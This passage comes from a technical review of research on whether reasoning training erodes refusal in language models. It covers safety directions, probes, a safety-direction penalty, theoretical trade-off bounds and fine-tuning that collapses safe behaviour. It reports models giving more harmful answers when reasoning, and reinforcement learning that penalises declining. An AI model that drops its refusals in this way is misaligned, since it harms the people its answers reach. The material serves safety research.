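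$$s = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{i=1}^{520}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{refuse}}-h^{(i)}_{\text{comply}}\right), \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

The reasoning direction $\hat{R}$ comes from the same kind of subtraction, with correct solutions in place of refusals and incorrect solutions in place of compliance. Zhu and colleagues computed it separately for four sets of competition and science problems and averaged the results.

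They compared the reasoning and refusal directions with a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They first adjusted for hidden states varying much more in some directions than in others. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, so moving toward better reasoning means moving slightly away from refusal. Its average size was about 0.13 in the middle-to-late layers, where reasoning training had most disturbed the processing of harmful requests. In the last three layers of the 7B model, it was much more negative, at around −0.7.

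These cosines depend on how the directions were built. The correct solutions were reference answers, while the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction may partly separate two styles of text. The safety direction relies on a single refusal sentence, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss other ways of refusing. The adjustment is also fragile because they estimated the variation from 600 hidden states, too few for 2,048 dimensions. The estimated variation is zero in at least 1,449 dimensions, so a small constant they added determines how much those dimensions count.

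They next measured displacement, meaning how far reasoning training moved the hidden states along the safety direction:

$$d_S = (h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})\cdot\hat{S}$$

A negative value means a move away from refusal. In the 7B model, the five most affected layers all moved away from refusal, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward refusal and others away from it, and the average was almost zero, even though the model's safety had fallen nearly as much as in the 7B model.

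Among prompts whose harmfulness changed, displacement correlated with that change at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that harm increased more on prompts that moved further from refusal. But they used signed displacement, so a positive correlation would mean the opposite, unless they calculated the change in harm as the earlier score minus the later one.

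### Recognizing harm without refusing

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it was about 98% accurate before and after the models' reasoning training. A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt. Before reasoning training, it did better in some layers than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterwards it did so in none. They concluded that the models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition.

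The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong, because the models still refused about 80% and 75% of the harmful requests after reasoning training. The second probe's accuracy also had little room to fall. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" would be right 91% of the time.

The second probe may have failed for another reason. It read the hidden state before the model had written anything, but after reasoning training, the model's thinking may determine whether it complies. Long thinking appeared in 46% of the 3B model's responses to harmful prompts and 60% of the 7B model's. About 40% of those responses were harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of responses without long thinking. If compliance is now determined during thinking, the probe would fail even if reasoning training had left the safety direction unchanged.

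### The Safety-Direction Penalty

If movement along the safety direction causes the loss of safety, preventing that movement should prevent the loss. The Safety-Direction Penalty adds the squared displacement to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_{S_\ell}^2$$

Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reasoning training, so they could compute the displacement by running each reasoning example through the model with the LoRA update switched on and then off. The training needs no refusals or harmful prompts, apart from those used earlier to find the direction. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the results were as follows, all in percent:

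| | Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B chat model | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B chat model | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
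| 7B, with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

Both safety scores returned to roughly where they had started. GPQA accuracy ended 3.8 and 2.0 points below the original chat models. The more relevant baseline is the same reasoning training without the penalty. Compared with that, accuracy was 2.7 points lower for the 3B model and 4.5 points lower for the 7B model, or 12 and 20 questions out of 448. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy, or the differences may be noise.

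The low rate of harmful answers from the 3B model is misleading. Zhu and colleagues sorted its 300 responses by type and counted 270 as refusals, but only 89 of those were ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, 56 of which contained some harmful content. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the rate from 10% to 28.7%. The unpenalized model's rate of 20.3% might rise too, since they didn't sort its responses in the same way.

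The 7B model became safer in a different way. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by stopping it from thinking at length about harmful requests. With the penalty, long thinking appeared in 18% of its responses to harmful prompts, down from 60%, but about 40% of the responses that contained it were still harmful.

For the 3B model, the choice of layers and of $\gamma$ also made a large difference. Penalizing only the seven most affected layers nearly eliminated the displacement there, but the rate of harmful answers stayed at 18.7%. It fell to 10% only when Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to 14 layers. With those 14 layers, they tried six increasing values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 5 and got rates of 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%. Strengthening the penalty should change the rate more smoothly than this, so much of the variation between runs is probably due to chance.

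### Models that did not lose safety

Zhu and colleagues set out to explain a loss of safety that appeared only in the 3B and 7B Qwen models. When they fine-tuned a 14B Qwen2.5 model on the same kind of data in two separate runs, its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 7.0% to 6.3% in one run and 4.7% in the other. Its GPQA accuracy rose from 38.4% to 46.7% and 44.2%, respectively. On these measures, the 14B model got better at reasoning without becoming less safe.

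The 14B model is an imperfect counterexample because it did not learn to reason at length. It almost never produced long thinking, even on competition problems, and its AIME scores were mixed. In the smaller models, most of the harmful answers came with long thinking.

The other runs can't show whether better reasoning comes at the expense of safety, because the training damaged reasoning. Gemma 3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, but its AIME scores also fell. Ministral 3 3B gave slightly fewer harmful answers, and its GPQA accuracy dropped from 41.5% to 19.0%.

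The same difficulty affects the 3B and 7B runs, where safety did fall. Reasoning training barely improved these models' benchmark scores, and two of the six scores went down. If safety and reasoning conflicted, safety should fall most where reasoning improved most. But among these runs, GPQA scores rose most in the 14B model, which lost no safety.

### Overlap in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions in a model's weights. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the math improvement and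 the harmfulness than keeping the part along random directions did.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on math data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then deleted the part of the update along the top directions. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting random directions did, but it reduced math accuracy faster. They found similar results for models trained only on safe answers, and concluded that this kind of filtering can't suppress harm without a comparable loss of ability.

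This is good evidence of overlap, and it covers more models than the Zhu experiments. But Ponkshe and colleagues tested filters applied to a finished update, so their result doesn't rule out a training method that produces a better update. Their main measure of overlap also ignores sign, so two updates that push the weights in opposite ways along a direction score the same as two that push the same way. In the models trained only on safe answers, the math update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did, which could mean either that learning math interferes with safety or that it helps.

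They also found that activations on harmful prompts and on math prompts occupy largely overlapping sets of directions. This can be true even though Zhu and colleagues' harm probe is 98% accurate, because a probe needs only one direction in which harmful and harmless prompts differ, while the overlap measure compares the directions in which activations vary most.

### Switching off reasoning instead

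In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) ran roughly the reverse of Yan and colleagues' neuron experiment on attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. For each head in several older chat models, they trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless questions and another to separate correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. Within the first 11 layers, they then disabled the 10% of heads whose probes did best on the commonsense task by setting those heads' weights to zero.

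Afterwards, the commonsense probes fell to about chance level, while the probes for harmful questions stayed close to 100% accurate. The models' behavior followed the same pattern:

| | Commonsense accuracy before | After | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.42% | 23.83% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.69% | 33.41% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.30% | 32.79% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

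Hu and colleagues concluded that these models refuse by recognizing surface patterns, without needing to reason about why a request is harmful. If so, refusal doesn't depend on the parts of the model that reasoning uses, at least for plainly worded requests.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. In the first 11 layers, the commonsense probes were near chance level before the intervention, so the choice of the best heads there may have been partly random. Hu and colleagues don't report disabling random heads for comparison. A damaged model can also score well on safety because it fails to write anything useful. And answering a commonsense question takes far less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

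The two experiments are compatible, because math can depend on neurons that refusal uses even if refusal does not depend on the heads that commonsense answers use. Recognizing an obviously harmful request is also easy, and a network may be able to do it in many places at once, so that it still recognizes the request after losing some of them.

### Why overlap does not show a shortage of capacity

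Suppose a network has two neurons with activations $x$ and $y$, its tendency to refuse harmful requests is $x+y$, and its skill at math is $x-y$. Switching off either neuron affects both, so refusal and math share all their neurons. The network can still have any combination of the two. For example, setting $x=4$ and $y=1$ gives a refusal score of 5 and a math score of 3.

Training on math alone could still weaken refusal in this network. Because nothing in the training objective protects refusal, training might raise the math score by lowering $y$, even though raising $x$ would have improved both. The trade-off is avoidable here, but it is forced in a network with only one neuron, where refusal is $x$ and math is $-x$, because no setting improves both. Ablations and overlap measures don't distinguish a forced trade-off from an avoidable one.

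The argument has the same gap for real networks, which have far more than two neurons. The experiments show that math training can disturb refusal when the objective doesn't include refusal. Adding the penalty to the objective returned the 7B model's rate of harmful answers to its original level, with the same network, data and size of LoRA update. If the network lacked the capacity for both safety and reasoning, this should have clearly reduced reasoning performance, but the measured drop is small enough to be noise.

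A shortage of capacity would also need a definition that researchers can test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers one in a toy model, where $N$ is the model's capability and $\mathcal{B}$ is the burden of all the corrections needed to make it safe. The remaining headroom is

$$H = 1-\frac{\mathcal{B}}{N}$$

and it runs out when the burden equals the budget. The same paper warns that this budget is conceptual and does not count parameters, because corrections made during training do not lock weights. A neuron that helps with refusal remains available for math. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, likewise finds that the evidence on alignment taxes calls for measuring safety and usefulness together, and does not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

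It is easier to test whether the conflict affects the whole network or only part of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) ranks a model's attention heads by how strongly safety and usefulness conflict in them and divides them into groups of equal size. It then applies the same safety training to one group at a time, with all other heads frozen. Every run trains the same number of heads for the same number of steps, so any difference in lost ability between groups must come from which heads were trained. If safety training on low-conflict heads made the model safe and left reasoning intact, that would refute the claim that making a finished reasoning model safe must weaken its reasoning, however much the two functions overlap elsewhere in the network.

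## Mathematical accounts of when the trade-off is unavoidable

Ablations and overlap measures show that safety and reasoning share parts of a network, but they don't show whether improving one has to hurt the other. Answering that requires a mathematical argument, whose conclusion can be trusted only as far as its assumptions.

### The best trade-off for a small change

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, considers a model's hidden state at one layer and supposes that safety corresponds to a single direction in it. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in the safety direction, and $c$ a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises some capability fastest. Safety training shifts the hidden state by $\delta$. The safety gain and the capability change are the parts of the shift that lie along each direction:

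$$\Delta_S = v\cdot\delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c\cdot\delta$$

The shift can have length at most $B$. Young ties this limit to the KL penalty, because for small shifts the KL divergence from the original model grows roughly with the square of the shift's length. Without the limit, a developer could raise both scores as far as they liked by making the shift longer, unless the two directions were exactly opposite.

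To find the best trade-off, let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v$ and $c$. Draw one axis along $c$ and a second at right angles to it, in the plane that contains $v$. Then $v$ has coordinates $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. The best shift lies in this plane too, since any part outside it uses up length without changing either score. If the shift has coordinates $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, then

$$\Delta_C = \delta_1, \qquad \Delta_S = \delta_1\cos\alpha + \delta_2\sin\alpha, \qquad \delta_1^2+\delta_2^2 \le B^2$$

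Fixing the capability change fixes $\delta_1$. The only remaining choice is $\delta_2$, and the largest value the limit allows is $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$. Substituting this gives the Pareto frontier:

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

For example, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* reports a cosine of about −0.13 between the reasoning and safety directions. With $B=1$, the safest shift points along $v$, which gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.13 units of capability. If the developer forbids any loss of capability, $\Delta_C$ is 0 and the largest safety gain is $\sin\alpha$, or 0.99. If the developer requires a capability gain of 0.13, the safety gain can still reach 0.97. These units are fractions of the largest change that the limit allows, so a loss of 0.13 does not mean 13 points on a test.

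Young summarizes the overlap as a tax rate, $\tau$. For one capability it is $\cos^2\alpha$, which here is about 0.017. For several capabilities, it is the squared length of the part of $v$ that their directions can jointly reproduce. Holding all of them fixed leaves a safety gain of

$$B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

Small overlaps can add up, because the tax rates of capability directions sum when the directions are at right angles to one another. With 25 such skills, each at a cosine of −0.13, $\tau$ is 0.42 and the remaining safety gain is 0.76; with 59, almost none of the gain remains. How much safety gain is lost by protecting "reasoning" therefore depends on whether it is one skill or dozens of independent ones, which the formula doesn't determine.

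### Conflict and mutual help have the same tax rate

In the formula, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0 at $\alpha=0$, so $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$ and safety and capability rise together. The trade-off is unavoidable at 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S=-\Delta_C$. Young instead describes the trade-off as unavoidable at $\alpha=0$, with safety gains bringing nearly equal losses in capability.

The tax rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because squaring the cosine discards its sign. The table shows this for $B=1$. Its last column gives the largest safety gain available if capability may rise but not fall.

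| $\cos\alpha$ | Tax rate $\tau$ | Capability change under the safest shift | Safety gain with no capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.7 | 0.71 |
| −0.13 | 0.017 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.7 | 0.49 | +0.7 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

A tax rate of 1 can therefore mean either that every safety gain reduces capability or that every safety gain increases it. $\tau$ alone does not distinguish these cases, and neither does the weight-overlap measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used. Young does allow for mutual gains in a separate result on "negative tax", where a capability improvement that points partly toward safety adds to the safety gain.

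The corrected geometry also shows that the trade-off is unavoidable only in special cases. With one capability, the safety and capability directions must be exactly opposite. With several, $v$ must be exactly opposite to a combination of the capability directions with positive weights; otherwise, some shift will improve safety without lowering any capability. Even with the cosine of −0.7 in the last layers of the 7B Qwen model, 71% of the safety gain is available without lowering capability.

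Young also applies the geometry to two safety goals at once, such as refusing harmful requests and staying helpful on harmless ones. Suppose better reasoning helps one goal and hurts the other. Young claims that holding reasoning fixed then always eases the conflict between the goals. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two goals, and $a$ and $b$ their cosines with reasoning. Once reasoning is fixed, the cosine between the goals becomes

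$$\frac{\rho-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

With $\rho=-0.3$, $a=-0.4$ and $b=0.4$, this is −0.17, so the conflict eases. But with $\rho=-0.9$, $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.1$, it is −0.99, so the conflict gets worse. The proof assumes that dividing by a number below 1 raises the result, which is false when the numerator is negative. Preserving reasoning can help a model avoid over-refusal while it becomes safer, but Young's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

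### One shift for every prompt

The biggest simplification in this geometry is using a single shift $\delta$ to represent the effect of training on every prompt. Training changes the weights, and the resulting shift in the hidden state differs from prompt to prompt. Young acknowledges this and treats $\delta$ as an average, which suits benchmark scores better than worst-case attacks.

The simplification matters even more for reasoning models, because the prompts that call for refusal differ from those that call for mathematics. A weight change could move hidden states toward refusal on harmful requests and leave them unchanged on competition problems, so reasoning would lose nothing even if the two directions were exactly opposite. The probes that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones suggest that models have the information this would require.

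The geometry is also a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes to the starting model. Larger changes may rotate the safety and capability directions.

The cosine in the worked example also only loosely matches the one in Young's theory. Young defines the capability direction as the gradient of a performance score, while the example uses a difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The theory also requires rescaling the hidden states by how strongly each direction affects the model's output, which the Fisher information measures, but Zhu and colleagues rescaled them by how much they vary. The example therefore illustrates the formula but does not estimate the size of the actual trade-off.

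Young measured no cosines. Young cites Huang and colleagues' safety-tax results as a fit to the theory, but this assumes that reasoning shares machinery with safety and so has a high tax rate. Young describes such fits as retrospective and does not count them as evidence.

### Bounds based on overlapping data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, allow the model to behave differently on different prompts. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who looked for safety neurons.) In their setting, a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on task data and wants to keep it safe. Most of the mathematics also applies to the reverse case, where a developer trains a reasoning model on safety data and wants to keep its reasoning.

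They analyze two strategies. In the first, the developer mixes safety data into the training and minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\hat{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on safety. The hat marks a stand-in dataset, since developers often can't get the data that originally made the model safe. Chen and colleagues then bound two gaps. The safety gap is how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss, and the capability gap is the same quantity for the task data.

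One term in their bound on the safety gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ as the weight on safety, $\lambda$, increases. The other terms measure how far the stand-in prompts and responses differ from the originals, and they vanish if the two datasets match. Within this guarantee, more weight on safety therefore can't make up for badly matched safety data.

The bound on the capability gap is more relevant to the safety tax:

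$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda\sum_{x\ \text{in both}}\hat{p}(x)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

The sum runs only over prompts that occur in both datasets. Here $\hat{p}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence compares the two datasets' responses to $x$. Suppose shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data, the divergence on each is 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The capability gap is then at most 0.01. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, and the best model fits the task data perfectly however much weight the developer puts on safety.

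Harmful requests and competition mathematics share almost no prompts, so the paper's main theorem implies that reasoning need not decline at all, despite the word "fundamental" in the title.

This conclusion relies on generous assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the network can reproduce the desired responses exactly, and their proof compares the trained model with one that gives ideal safety responses to safety prompts and ideal task responses to task prompts. Assuming that such a network exists rules out limited capacity as a cause of the trade-off. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which real training may not find. Finally, it treats prompts as overlapping only if they are identical, though training a real network on one prompt also affects its responses to similar ones.

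The theorem still helps narrow down the causes of a capability loss. If the datasets share no prompts, the loss must come from limited capacity or from training that falls short of the best solution. If they share prompts, it can also come from incompatible target responses. For example, a question about synthesizing a toxic compound could have a full answer in a chemistry dataset and a refusal in a safety dataset, and no model can always give both.

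In the second strategy, the developer uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model. The safety gap then grows by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the safety loss can change in that region. Chen and colleagues also claim that the capability gap shrinks by at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/2K$, where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss and $K$ is an upper bound on how quickly that gradient changes.

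The claim about capability can't hold for very small $\varepsilon$, because a model restricted to tiny changes can improve only slightly. The proof takes a step of length $\lVert g\rVert/K$, so the result requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least that large. For a smaller $\varepsilon$, the same argument guarantees an improvement of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/2$. With this correction, increasing $\varepsilon$ guarantees more capability until $\varepsilon$ reaches $\lVert g\rVert/K$. It also allows more damage to safety, but the safety result is an upper bound, so the damage need not occur. The same is true of the results on mixing data.

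Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 responses that they treated as the safety data, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other datasets. Stand-in responses from GPT-4 preserved performance on Orca better than an older OpenAI model's responses to the same prompts. The capability gap was smallest for a dataset of code edits, which overlaps little with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. Keeping the weights close to the aligned model's limited capability more than mixing in data did.

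These results fit the theory, but Orca is not a collection of refusals, and the experiments measured only loss on the datasets. They show how two kinds of instruction data interfere with each other, but didn't test whether a model starts answering harmful requests.

### Updates that curve toward sensitive directions

Ordinary training may not lead to a network that is both safe and capable, even if one exists. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what gradient descent does when a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on harmless data without doing anything to protect its safety.

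Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, which may seem surprising given how many dimensions the weights have. If safety depends on $d$ of the $n$ directions in the weights, a random update has on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. For a model with 3 billion weights and 3,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in a million. To explain the damage, Springer and colleagues propose that the path of training bends.

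Their theory has three conditions. Safety depends on a small number of directions, in which small movements do a lot of damage. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions. And as the weights move, the gradient turns toward them, which the authors call curvature coupling. If $g$ is the initial gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the movement after a short time $t$ is

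$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg+O(t^3)$$

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The third gives the next term a larger component there, so movement in those directions grows with $t^2$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with $t^4$.

A network with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x-kxy$ and the safety loss be $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, where $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive and both weights start at zero. The initial gradient has no component along $y$, so training first raises only $x$. But once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss. The weight $y$ then grows as $kt^2/2$, and the safety loss grows as $\lambda k^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, so a check early in training would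 give little warning of the later increase.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. That claim depends largely on curvature coupling, which they assume and did not measure, because computing it for a large model takes too much computation. The claim also assumes that the developer does nothing to protect safety during training. In the two-weight network, a developer who holds $y$ at zero can still lower the fine-tuning loss by raising $x$.

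Springer and colleagues say much the same about real networks. They argue that removing the sensitive directions from the update once is not enough, because those directions move during training, but they don't rule out methods that keep tracking them. Their result therefore doesn't establish a limit on all recipes, only on one family of them.

The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It approximates the safety loss with a quadratic formula whose error can be of order $t^3$, and for small $t$ that is larger than $t^4$. The error can change the conclusion. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight network is instead

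$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(y-\tfrac{k}{2}x^2\right)^2$$

This has the same curvature at the starting point, so all three conditions still hold. But the safe region is now a curved valley, and because $y$ grows as $kx^2/2$, training follows the valley floor almost exactly and the model loses almost no safety. The three conditions therefore don't determine whether a bending path leaves the safe region or stays within it.

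In their experiments, Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety is most sensitive to a small number of directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of responses to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5. Some of the average ratings were:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
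|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that some loss of safety is unavoidable. Two of their own runs contradict this. When they trained Llama with LoRA on math problems or dialogue summaries, its harmfulness rating was 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training. The same math problems made Qwen far more harmful, though they trained Qwen at twice the learning rate. The runs also can't show a trade-off with reasoning, because the researchers measured only harmfulness, not whether the models got better at math.

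They also tested whether the size of the final weight change in the sensitive directions predicts harmfulness. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety. When they used LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The score uses only the final weight change, so it can't show whether the path curved during training, and the experiments did not test the fourth-power law.

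### Whether the cost shrinks as models get wider

If a conflict comes from a shortage of room, it should ease in larger models. Young makes this precise in terms of width, the number $d$ of values in the hidden state. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap a little. Young splits the tax rate accordingly:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

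The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from overlaps that would remain in an infinitely wide network, and the second, $R(d)$, comes from crowding. If $m$ capabilities have no real connection to safety and their directions are random, $R(d)$ averages $m/d$. For 100 such capabilities, that is 0.049 at a width of 2,048 and 0.024 at 4,096. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, this average stays the same.

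Researchers could test whether the overlap is intrinsic in a family of models by measuring the tax rate for a task, such as competition mathematics, at several widths. If the rate falls toward zero as the models get wider, the overlap is incidental. If it levels off above zero, some of the overlap is intrinsic, and Young would call the trade-off fundamental.

The test needs the sign of the cosine as well as its square, because a tax rate that levels off could mean that safety and reasoning improve each other. Even a lasting conflict might not be strictly fundamental, because intrinsic overlap, as Young defines it, depends on the training data. Different data might therefore remove a tax that extra width does not. Young's examples of intrinsic overlap are persuasive writing and advanced chemistry, where the skill itself can do harm, and they give no reason to expect such overlap in competition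 mathematics.

The existing measurements don't provide this test. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the 0.13 that Zhu and colleagues found looks too large for crowding alone to explain, though their rescaling makes the comparison rough. They reported a single average across two model sizes, which can't show whether the cosine changes with size. The loss of safety didn't change steadily with model size, since it was absent at 14B.

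The October 2026 study *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* covers a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In it, Jeremy Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to correct specific faults and recorded how much training each correction took. A correction counted only if accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and risky stated preferences, such as seeking power. The compute required scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky preferences, so it fell slightly in the first case and grew more slowly than model size in the second.

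The smallest model met the target in only one of six runs on these two faults, because it lost capability as the training corrected it. This suggests that very small models may lose more capability when corrected. But Canale states that the study does not test whether corrections use up capability. The 2-point allowance could hide a small loss, and MMLU is a poor measure of reasoning. The models also differ in depth, width and pretraining, so the study can't isolate the effect of width.

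Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes the stronger claim that the tax is an artifact of ignoring model width. Across eight models in the Pythia family, scores on the commonsense test HellaSwag rose with size while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell. The correlation between the two scores was −0.989, but it became +0.963 when Amin divided both by the model's width. The same thing happened in four other families.

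Dividing by width can produce this reversal by itself. Suppose a small model scores 30 on reasoning and 45 on truthfulness, and a model ten times as wide scores 60 and 35, so reasoning rises with width while truthfulness falls. After dividing by relative width, the small model still has 30 and 45, but the large one has 6 and 3.5, so both scores fall. The positive correlation comes from dividing both scores by the same growing number. Amin acknowledges this risk and offers a separate check that involves no division.

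For the check, Amin compared the model's average representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts before and after the output projection, the last step, which turns the hidden state into word probabilities. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, their similarity fell from 0.725 in the hidden state to 0.639 after the projection, and a wider projection raised it to 0.805. However, this similarity doesn't measure how well the model answers either set of prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model, the projection increased the similarity, although a simple shortage of width should have caused a larger drop there. Amin attributes this to the smaller model still keeping the two skills in separate directions.

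These were also mostly base models, so the correlations don't measure how much safety training weakens reasoning. The paper's most suggestive comparison concerns training rather than width. On a related measure of internal similarity, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.025, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion scored 0.830. Amin credits better training data but can't separate its effect from those of the other changes between the two generations.

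## The argument that reasoning training teaches habits that conflict with refusal

A network with room for both reasoning and refusal can still learn to reason when it should refuse. Reasoning training teaches a model to reach an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, nearly every worked solution ends with an answer, and in reinforcement learning on math problems, only a correct answer earns the main reward. A model trained this way may learn to attempt everything, to persist when it meets an obstacle, and to explain the obstacle away, even though safety sometimes requires it to stop.

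*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains that if declining earns nothing, reinforcement learning selects against it across all the training data. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has an expected reward of 0.01 if it guesses and 0 if it declines.

If the problem is a habit rather than a shortage of capacity, training on data that shows the model when to stop should restore its refusals with little loss of reasoning ability.

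### Thinking on and off

Qwen3 models let the user switch off thinking, which leaves the chain of thought empty. Yan and colleagues compared the two modes on harmful requests from HEx-PHI and on math. All figures are percentages.

| | Harmful answers, thinking off | Thinking on | Math accuracy, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39 | 22.94 | 8.33 | 35.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76 | 15.72 | 15.00 | 43.14 |
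| Qwen3-32B | 7.63 | 23.12 | 11.67 | 42.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41 | 14.10 | 41.67 | 42.11 |

All four models also gave harmful answers more often on two other sets of harmful requests when they reasoned before answering. The weights are the same in both modes, so the models still had the ability to refuse these requests but used it less when reasoning.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers but barely changed math accuracy. The math scores appear to come from only 60 AIME problems, so a real gain of several points could have gone undetected, but that would still be much smaller than the 27 to 31 points the other three models gained. The increase in harmful answers is evidently not just a side effect of higher accuracy.

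### What models learn from worked solutions

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of training itself, rather than of switching thinking on, by fine-tuning eight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Harmful answers rose by an average of 5.27 points. The researchers then kept the story in each problem but replaced the math question with one that the model could answer by copying a word. After a story about a girl selling clips, for example, the new question was what she sold. Training on these copying questions lowered harmful answers by an average of only 0.05 points.

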